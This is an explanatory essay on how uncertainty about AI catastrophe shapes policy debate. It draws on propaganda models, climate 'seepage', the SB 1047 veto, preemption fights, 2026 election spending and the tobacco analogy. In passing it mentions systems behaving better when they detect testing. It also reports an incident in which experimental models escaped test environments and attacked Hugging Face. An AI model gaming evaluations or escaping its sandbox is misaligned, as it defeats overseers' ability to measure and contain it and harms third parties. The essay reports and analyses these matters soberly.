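Weatherall and colleagues had tobacco in mind, so applying their model to AI is an inference, but the arithmetic carries over easily. An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, and companies, universities, government institutes and hobbyists can all run one. A team that uses a dozen invented scenarios to check whether a system deceives its users gets a result about as noisy as a ten-trial study. Hundreds of such tests of a dangerous system would produce many reassuring results, even if every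 team were honest.

Small studies would also produce alarming results about a safe system. The example is symmetrical, so in about 26% of ten-trial studies of a harmless product, more than half the trials would suggest harm. Anyone who gains from alarm can therefore use the propagandist's method just as well. A company that tests its own systems and publishes only the results that suit it resembles the propagandist with a research budget.

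Real dangers may also be much rarer than 55 in 100. If a system does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, 99% of ten-run tests will miss it, and so will 37% of 1,000-run tests. A team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. After ten runs, a team could truthfully report that it found no evidence of the behaviour, but the report would give almost no reassurance.

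Researchers can often repeat an AI test cheaply, which is an advantage over medicine, but more runs reduce only random error. If the scenarios are unrealistic, or the system behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, 10,000 runs will give a precise measurement of the wrong thing. The model leaves this problem out, because every study in it is a fair test of the right thing. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, giving scientists credit for results that find nothing, and having teams pool small studies before they publish. All three would help with AI evaluations, but none would repair a badly designed one. Weatherall told Nautilus that Holman sees an arms race in which interested groups find cleverer ways around the new standard once regulators demand better evidence.

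### How far to trust the simulations

The simulated policymakers don't account for why someone is sending them particular studies, and they count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the team removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, but the pattern stayed much the same. A real official would probably discount a mailing from an industry group. Weatherall and colleagues think adjusting for filtered evidence might help, but they warn that some seemingly sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources leave a community permanently divided. Propagandists may also be respected scientists, as Seitz was, which gives officials less reason to discount what they send.

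Advice on how to organise science depends heavily on a model's assumptions. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, built a related model with ordinary citizens and no propagandist. When nobody favoured like-minded sources, close ties among scientists made the public less likely to settle on the correct theory. When people did favour such sources, the public did best with a moderately connected scientific community. Weatherall and colleagues, who modelled a hard problem with a propagandist, had found that policymakers did better when every scientist talked to every other. None of these results is a strong enough basis for redesigning a research field. The narrower conclusion that a selection of true results can mislead a careful reader is much safer, because anyone can check it by hand.

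Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone can't establish that selective sharing held back action on tobacco, so they rely on the historical record for that claim.

### When the pressure reaches the scientists

Real campaigners often attack scientists, whereas the propagandist in Weatherall's model does not interfere with them, and some researchers think these attacks have changed what scientists write. In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued that climate scientists had adopted some of their critics' framing even while rebutting them. In a summary for Shaping Tomorrow's World, also titled *Seepage*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky counted this as seepage only if scientists had adopted language or assumptions from outside science or from a few dissenters, and if these departed from earlier practice without good evidence or reasoning. He said in the University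 of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community* that the process was "leading us to overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

The team offered three psychological explanations. One is stereotype threat, in which people change their behaviour to avoid confirming an unflattering stereotype of their group, so scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a danger. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which a noisy minority gets so much attention that members of the majority wrongly think they are outnumbered and keep quiet. The last is the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that persuasion works on others more than on themselves. The evidence for stereotype threat is disputed. Murphy defends the idea in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* but concedes that some experiments on its effect on test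 performance have not replicated.

The seepage team's main example was the "pause". For about a decade after 1998 the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than usual, and opponents of climate policy claimed that global warming had stopped. The team examined more than 40 studies of the slowdown, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. All of them confirmed that the greenhouse effect was still warming the planet. But many scientists and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called the slowdown a "pause" or "hiatus". Warming had run faster than usual in the 15 years up to 2007, and the team's evidence for outside influence was that this had prompted no comparable burst of papers asking whether warming was turning catastrophic.

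Richard Betts, who led research on climate impacts at the UK Met Office, was not persuaded. HotWhopper (2015), a climate blog, quotes him as replying that short-term variability received "a lot of attention in the 1990s". He also thought that the rapid warming after 1992 needed no special explanation, because the cooling from a volcanic eruption was wearing off. Lewandowsky answered in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* that Betts had picked the wrong period, and quoted papers that presented the slowdown as a puzzle. One described it as "challenging the prevailing view" that human activity causes warming. Lewandowsky admitted that the disagreement was mostly about semantics and scientists' motives.

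It is hard to tell scientists' motives from their published papers. A scientist could write the same paper about the slowdown because critics have seized on it, because governments want forecasts for the next decade, or because it is interesting. Scientists' own accounts are more direct evidence, at least of how they communicate. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Lewandowsky he suspected that attacks on his public statements caused him "to water down what I say".

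In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) tried to strengthen the argument with a simulation. They gave 1,000 simulated scientists the real record of global temperatures from 1950 to 2017, one year at a time. Each scientist began with a 1% belief in climate change. Every year, the scientists calculated the warming trend over the years they could remember, usually 15. They multiplied their odds by 10 raised to the power of that trend, so warming strengthened the belief and cooling weakened it. Then they shared their trends with one another in five rounds of discussion. A minority of contrarians remembered only three years and subtracted a fixed amount from every trend before treating it as evidence.

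Without contrarians, the simulated scientists were virtually certain of climate change by about 2000. Only the built-in bias kept any of them in denial. Short memories alone did not, because enough short trends pointed upwards. When contrarians made up 3% of the community, roughly their share among real climate scientists, they had almost no effect. When they were more numerous, or got more than their share of the discussion, they delayed agreement but never prevented it. They held back the simulated public more easily, but only when they sent far more of the messages it heard than their numbers justified, up to half of the total.

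This supports less of the original idea than the title suggests. The simulated scientists have no reputations to protect and fear no one, so the simulations cannot test whether hostility makes real scientists more timid. They reach agreement late because they accept short, badly chosen trends from contrarians at face value, which is close to selective sharing inside science. The effect was also weak in the case that prompted the argument. For the years of the supposed pause, the simulations showed clear signs of seepage only when contrarians supplied at least a fifth of what scientists heard. The real American public had also accepted climate change about as widely twenty years before the simulated public did.

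Sceptics have turned the seepage argument against the climate consensus. *A key admission regarding climate memes* (2015), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, argues that if stories from outside science can shape what scientists think, they may also have helped to create that consensus. The logic is sound, and psychology alone can't settle the matter. A better test is to compare scientists' predictions with what happened.

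### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, gathered studies that compared the IPCC's projections with what later happened. In 2001 the panel projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models assessed for the panel's 2007 report. Temperatures were closer to the projections. The world warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was within the range of the 2001 report but towards the top. The panel's first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but the errors since then had mostly been underestimates, the opposite of what critics who accused the panel of alarmism would expect.

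Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They saw it in how the panel treated the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or longer. By 2007 scientists knew that parts of the ice were changing much faster than their models had predicted, but they could not reliably forecast the change. The panel projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, assuming that the ice would keep flowing much as it had, and explained in a caveat what it had left out. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated as much as 2 metres. The panel had been open about what it did not know, but anyone who took only the range from the report would have concluded that the unknown part was small.

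Scientists also remember what happens to those who raise a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They were right about the chemistry, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010 to 2011, after an unusually long cold spell in the upper atmosphere, a hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form over the Arctic. Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too cautious.

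Even so, they doubt that fear of attack explains most of the pattern. The IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, while the fiercest attacks came in the United States, and the underestimates began before some of the worst attacks. Scientists were just as reluctant to accept dramatic claims where no industry had a stake. Many geologists, for example, resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Researchers learn to treat a false claim of an effect as a worse mistake than a missed one, and they risk losing their colleagues' respect if they overclaim. Political pressure also encourages caution, so a cautious projection alone isn't enough to tell whether its authors were frightened or following normal scientific habits. This is a serious difficulty for the seepage argument, and Oreskes, one of that argument's main proponents, co-wrote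 the paper that raises it.

The case for "least drama" has limits. Brysse and colleagues looked at a handful of quantities, measured over a couple of decades at most, and several of the studies they relied on used much the same data. They accept that projections could also lag behind events because of how the climate itself behaves. A model that leaves out fast-moving ice will underestimate sea-level rise regardless of how cautious its makers are.

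AI researchers may have similar habits of restraint, and the label "doomer" could discourage them just as "alarmist" discouraged some climate scientists. But some of them work for companies that may benefit when people believe their products are very powerful, which could raise their estimates. Because no AI catastrophe has happened, nobody can check forecasts of one against outcomes, the way climate scientists checked the IPCC's projections.

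## Who has used uncertainty about AI risk to argue against oversight?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, argued against it on the grounds that there had been no AI catastrophe to study. The bill, introduced by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause "critical harm", such as helping someone make a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. Much of the bill was process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as testing and reporting duties. Such rules also produce evidence about risk.

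The bill's opponents included investors and trade groups with money at stake, but also members of Congress from Wiener's own party, and they used some of the same phrases. The record shows what they wrote, when, and sometimes who was paying, but their motives are mostly guesswork.

### The evidence argument against SB 1047

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or dangerous weapons resulting from advanced models. She contrasted this with "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study (Lofgren, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in Congress, including Anna Eshoo, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to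 the speaker of the state assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

Lofgren's footnote for "little scientific evidence" cites one paper, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, on the effects of openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. Kapoor's team concluded that there was too little research to measure how much risk these models add beyond what people can already do with older technology. In the letter, Lofgren treated this shortage of studies on one class of models as a shortage of evidence of harm from advanced models in general. This could easily be an honest mistake.

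Lofgren's better argument was about the tests. The bill would have made developers liable for judging whether a model could cause critical harm, but nobody had yet agreed on a reliable way to find out, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency whose guidance developers were meant to follow, had not finished writing it. Such a law might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Lofgren also supported the bill's whistleblower protections, and she and Eshoo praised its public reporting requirements. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a wish to keep the evidence from appearing. They say their staff consulted venture capitalists and industry as well as academics and civil society. Any claim that those conversations shaped Lofgren's view, or that representing part of Silicon Valley did, would be a guess.

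The two also cited "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about its scope and definitions as a reason not to legislate. That argument drew on researchers' open disagreements with one another.

Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that the bill was not about science-fiction threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would have covered, had both said their models could pose a chemical and biological weapons threat. An expert who had tested one model for biological risks said such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Wiener pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft of its guidance, and argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. That month, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership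 from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

Lofgren and Wiener could both be right on the facts, because she asked for evidence of harm and he offered evidence that models were becoming able to cause it. They disagreed about the standard of proof. Some of his evidence came from the companies that sell the models, which some critics see as a reason to discount it.

Industry groups made the claim more bluntly. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations, including the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto because the harms were "entirely theoretical". They correctly noted that nobody had yet used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. They then quoted "the latest independent academic research" as concluding that language models cannot learn independently and so "pose no existential threat to humanity".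 Their footnote links to ScienceDaily, a website that republishes press releases. The quotation is also about a different risk from the one SB 1047 addressed, which was people misusing AI. A model that already knows enough could help someone make a pathogen even if it can't teach itself new skills. When the assembly passed the bill, a Chamber of Progress director said in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) that the legislature was acting on "science fiction fantasies".

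The groups also had a reasonable argument that didn't depend on the probability of disaster. They wanted the state to leave the development of models alone and punish people who misuse AI, since a developer can't control everything its users do.

### The investors' case

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, had the most obvious financial stake. a16z (2024) told Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Its objections were mainly legal and financial. It argued that the bill would catch start-ups despite the $100 million threshold, burden interstate commerce, and duplicate laws that already ban biological weapons. One objection was about uncertainty, and it was a good one. Executives would have had to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, although nobody can measure those risks precisely. Their lawyers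 would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the disclosures less informative.

In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought investors should be one voice among several, but said that on SB 1047, "I was actually driving the conversation". That is his own estimate of his influence, and it may be too high.

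Six days later Casado (2024) published *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, the best-known version of the investors' evidence argument. It came out eleven weeks after the veto, so it played no part in defeating SB 1047. It addressed the hundreds of other AI bills then before American legislatures. Its central idea is marginal risk, the new risk that a technology adds to those that existing systems already pose. Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI".

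The idea is sound, and academics had proposed it first. If a model gives someone planning a poisoning only the information a library would, regulating the model costs money and prevents nothing. Casado could also cite past warnings of harms that had mostly not occurred. Many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with, in his words, "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

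But Casado concluded that "AI appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. A good safety record for cars is no evidence about weapons, and the record of past models is weak evidence about more capable ones. He also didn't say how much understanding would be enough or who would have to produce it. SB 1047 would have required developers to do some of that work. His firm, a16z, has since written the same test into its proposals for federal law, according to *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*.

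### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, writing that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and that he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (Newsom, 2024). He did not explain what such an analysis would contain, or what result would have persuaded him to sign. He also rejected the lobbyists' position. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve".

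Newsom's most specific objection was that the bill covered too little. He thought that by singling out the most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Someone who wanted less regulation would be unlikely to make that argument. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto but took up only his point about empirical data. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener replied that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, which doesn't supply the missing evidence.

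Newsom opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry in mind. Whether lobbying changed his decision is unknown. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

After the veto, calls for "evidence-based policy" multiplied. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, conceded that the callers were broadly right about the lack of evidence, because nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a bioweapon. It proposed judging them by whether they would say what evidence should trigger action. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had come close to doing this with colleagues, proposing a plan to match possible findings to policy responses in advance. Lofgren's first letter, Casado's essay and Newsom's message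 named no trigger. That alone doesn't make the writers insincere, since politicians seldom commit themselves so precisely, but it left the bill's supporters with no way to meet the demand for evidence.

*The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, may be the most careful case for waiting. It argues that SB 1047 would set a precedent for regulating new technologies on almost entirely speculative risks. It also argues that evidence of danger, if it emerged, would probably push the federal government to act, and that the federal government was better placed than California to regulate advanced AI. The claim that Washington would respond can be checked. For the next two years, much of the political effort in Washington went into stopping the states from regulating AI.

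### Overriding state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to stop states enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

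Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules could implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws.

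By then Colorado had already weakened its 2024 AI act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". This sequence doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, since Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the act themselves.

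Uncertainty about AI catastrophe played a smaller part in the push for a federal override of state AI laws than it had in California. Supporters of an override mostly complained that companies would face 50 sets of rules and fall behind China. This argument can also be made in good faith, and some people who aren't sympathetic to the industry accept it. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but thought AI safety was a matter for Congress.

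Still, the two arguments together favour delay, because if states leave AI to Washington while Washington waits for evidence, nobody acts in the meantime. A person could sincerely believe both without noticing this, but a company that wanted no rules could also support both without having to deny that AI is dangerous.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a national AI standard nor an override of state laws, and states have continued to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly passing AI rules despite the president's warning. The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*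 (2026). The bill as introduced would bar states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Outsiders would learn how dangerous the systems are through such rules, so what they learn would depend heavily on how demanding the federal versions are. On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

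Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is now more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the new Congress as a chance for light regulation.

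### September 2026: from doubt to "hoax"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His thread had 173 million views within about two weeks.

The public was already worried about AI when Coxon gave the warning. OpenAI had recently reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure test environments, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. Nobody died, and the incident is weak evidence about the odds of extinction, but it made the phrase "entirely theoretical" harder to defend. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *Congress is under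 pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of Congress became more willing to regulate AI.

Trump responded on 14 September with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026). He thought this hoax was "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

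Lofgren had said the evidence was missing. Trump went well beyond doubt by calling the danger a hoax, because he was claiming to know that it was false and that the people warning of it were conspiring. The surveys of AI researchers can't show that the danger is real, but they are evidence against a hoax, because many respondents already reported a serious chance of disaster in 2023.

Two arguments in the posts still deserve an answer. One was that slowing down would give China the lead. The other was the question of why AI companies would ask for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump treated the question as proof of bad faith, but it is worth asking of any company that calls for rules on its own industry.

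Trump's allies had made the accusation first. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and a technology investor, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections. Basu (2026) reports these remarks in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Basu also thinks that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of Trump's motives.

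### Was the backlash a campaign?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines whether the attacks on people who warn about AI were spontaneous. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before and spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

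Many of the busiest accounts had links to the industry or the White House. They included a16z; Leading the Future, a political group that a16z's founders help fund; and Sacks's podcast. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as company hype. These groups had such different reasons for posting that a conspiracy seems unlikely.

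This is good evidence of who was posting but weak evidence that anyone organised it. The search began from keywords that matched the attacks, so the sample can't show how common such attacks were among everyone who doubted Coxon, and it probably missed sceptics who argued politely. The spikes could reflect either a plan or a reaction, because almost everyone interested in AI would have posted more after a thread with that many views. Johnston gives no matching count for accounts that took Coxon's side, and their posting might well have jumped too. The case for coordination rests on timing, shared themes and links between the accounts. Payments for posts, or a briefing note sent round in advance, would be much stronger evidence.

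Johnston also has an interest, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. He concedes that wealthy groups are also trying to spread the warnings and that they deserve scepticism.

These posts mostly did not exploit uncertainty. Three of the four lines of attack described above are aimed at people and organisations and have no bearing on the probability of a catastrophe. The other is a policy argument about liability. Its good-faith version is that courts can make a company pay for harm it causes, so regulators don't need to guess at the harm beforehand.

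### The money in the 2026 elections

Spending is easier to establish than coordination, because groups that pay for federal election advertising must report it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, at $72.3 million by 6 November, three days after the elections. Groups aligned with the industry had spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million. These figures come from the newsletter Transformer's tracker of official filings, and they may rise because reports on the final weeks were not due until 3 December. They are also approximate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put spending by Leading the Future alone at $28.4 million in mid-October, which is more than the later total for all industry-aligned groups.

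The balance had reversed during the year. A snapshot of the same tracker from the first half of 2026 shows $8.15 million on the industry side and $3.56 million on the other, according to Transformer.

Leading the Future's main donors were a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with Anna Brockman. They want a single federal law to replace the states' rules, and argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, the largest network in favour of regulation, and Amodei gave money to the network's super PACs. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. Teachers' unions and technology workers funded other pro-regulation groups, which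 are more concerned with who controls AI than with catastrophe.

Calling one side "industry" and the other "safety" therefore obscures the fact that Anthropic sells AI too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines both companies' money in a total of more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total is larger than the tracker's because it covers donations, including those to groups that don't have to name their donors, while the tracker covers only super PAC spending on races.

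The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The two main networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. An early advertisement against him warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and "crush innovation", according to NPR (2026). It did not address AI risk. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

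In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, and every candidate opposed by the two union- and worker-backed groups lost. Most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the money may have made little difference.

Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI at all. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns, including one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) also found advertisements in Texas that didn't mention AI, from groups including Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, which both belong to Public First, the network that wants more regulation. The spending was meant to win goodwill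 from future members of Congress, and these advertisements gave voters neither a warning about AI nor a reason to doubt one.

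## How well does the comparison with tobacco and climate fit AI?

Campaigners for AI regulation often compare AI companies with cigarette makers. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI companies do much of the research on whether their own products are safe and profit if the answer is reassuring, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies in the same position exploited early doubts. Hiscott concedes that the analogy has limits, because some AI executives publicise the dangers themselves.

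The table compares AI catastrophe in late 2026 with smoking in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report, and with climate change in 1998, the year of the American Petroleum Institute's leaked plan.

| | Smoking, 1964 | Climate change, 1998 | AI catastrophe, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mature is the evidence? | Large studies of smokers, plus animal and chemical tests | Well-understood physics and measured warming, but an uncertain final amount | Theory, laboratory tests and a few incidents |
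| Do experts agree? | Yes, that smoking causes lung cancer | Mostly; in 1995 the IPCC saw a "discernible human influence" | No; estimates run from under 0.01% to 99.9% |
| Who holds the data? | Public researchers had the studies of smokers; companies had their own tests of smoke | Mostly public bodies | Mostly the companies |
| Has the harm happened? | Yes, on a large scale | It had begun | No, though smaller incidents have |
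| Who profits from doubt? | Cigarette makers | Coal, oil and electricity companies | AI companies and investors who want light regulation |
| Who profits from alarm? | Few businesses | Makers of cleaner energy, to some extent | AI companies with a powerful product to sell, and groups whose funding depends on the risk |
| How reversible is the harm? | Partly; quitting lowers a smoker's risk | Only over centuries | Not at all, for extinction or a permanent loss of control |

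The comparison fits best on companies' control of data, which may be worse in AI. Epidemiologists could follow thousands of smokers without asking a cigarette company, but outsiders need an AI company's permission to study its unreleased models or internal tests. According to Hiscott, AI research was fairly open for decades but has become much more secretive since 2020. Universities aren't fully independent of the industry either. Hiscott cites a 2020 study in which 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A single small grant years earlier would count, so these ties were common but not necessarily strong.

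Kessler's ruling against the tobacco companies relied on the gap between what they knew and what they told the public. So far no leaked memo or court record shows an AI company privately convinced of a catastrophic danger that it publicly denied. OpenAI itself reported that its models had attacked Hugging Face, whereas Philip Morris kept its rat studies from being published. But a company that discloses one embarrassing incident may still be withholding others.

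AI differs most from smoking in how much harm a mistake could do. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI safety nonprofit, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a solo paper also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argued that AI may leave less room for error than the climate, which warms by a few degrees in a century. He compared a sudden leap to superintelligence to 100 degrees of warming in a week. The comparison illustrates how little time people would have to react, but it isn't evidence that such a leap is likely.

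### A sceptic of AI catastrophe is not a tobacco denier

By January 1964, the Surgeon General's advisers had estimated that the average smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer. Researchers in several countries had reached similar results by different methods, and experiments on animals and smoke suggested how the damage happened. A tobacco company that still called the question open was therefore rejecting a finding.

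Nobody has a comparable finding about AI catastrophe. The case for worrying rests on theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence, laboratory tests in which models misbehave, and a few real incidents. In September 2026, Amodei extrapolated from the Hugging Face attack and worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This warning is easier to check than most about AI, because people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether AI has become that capable. But it is one executive's projection from one incident, and damage on that scale would fall short of an AI catastrophe.

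Researchers who are alarmed also disagree with one another. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some of their estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because the estimates differ in time span and assumptions, averaging them would be meaningless.

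Larger panels don't settle the matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without threatening civilisation.

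Someone who doubts in 2026 that AI will cause a catastrophe is disagreeing with a forecast, while a tobacco executive in 1970 was disputing a measurement. Yampolskiy blurs this difference when he describes sceptics as doubting the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". Many people join that community because they are already worried, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among lung specialists, who didn't need to suspect cigarettes to enter the field. Yampolskiy reserves the word "deniers" for a more extreme group who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use.

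Few prominent sceptics fit that description. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, but as the title shows, he doesn't dismiss every danger. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, called imminent superintelligence speculative because it depended on more data and computing power continuing to produce better systems. He also thought that text and money might run out, and accepted that evidence might change his view. AI has improved enormously since then, so his doubt about whether more data and computing power would keep helping is weaker than it was. However, systems can become more capable without escaping human control, and his other doubts need separate answers.

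Trump's claim that the danger from AI is a hoax is further from the evidence than anything these sceptics wrote. Even his claim isn't quite like the tobacco industry's denials, because there is no established finding for him to deny.

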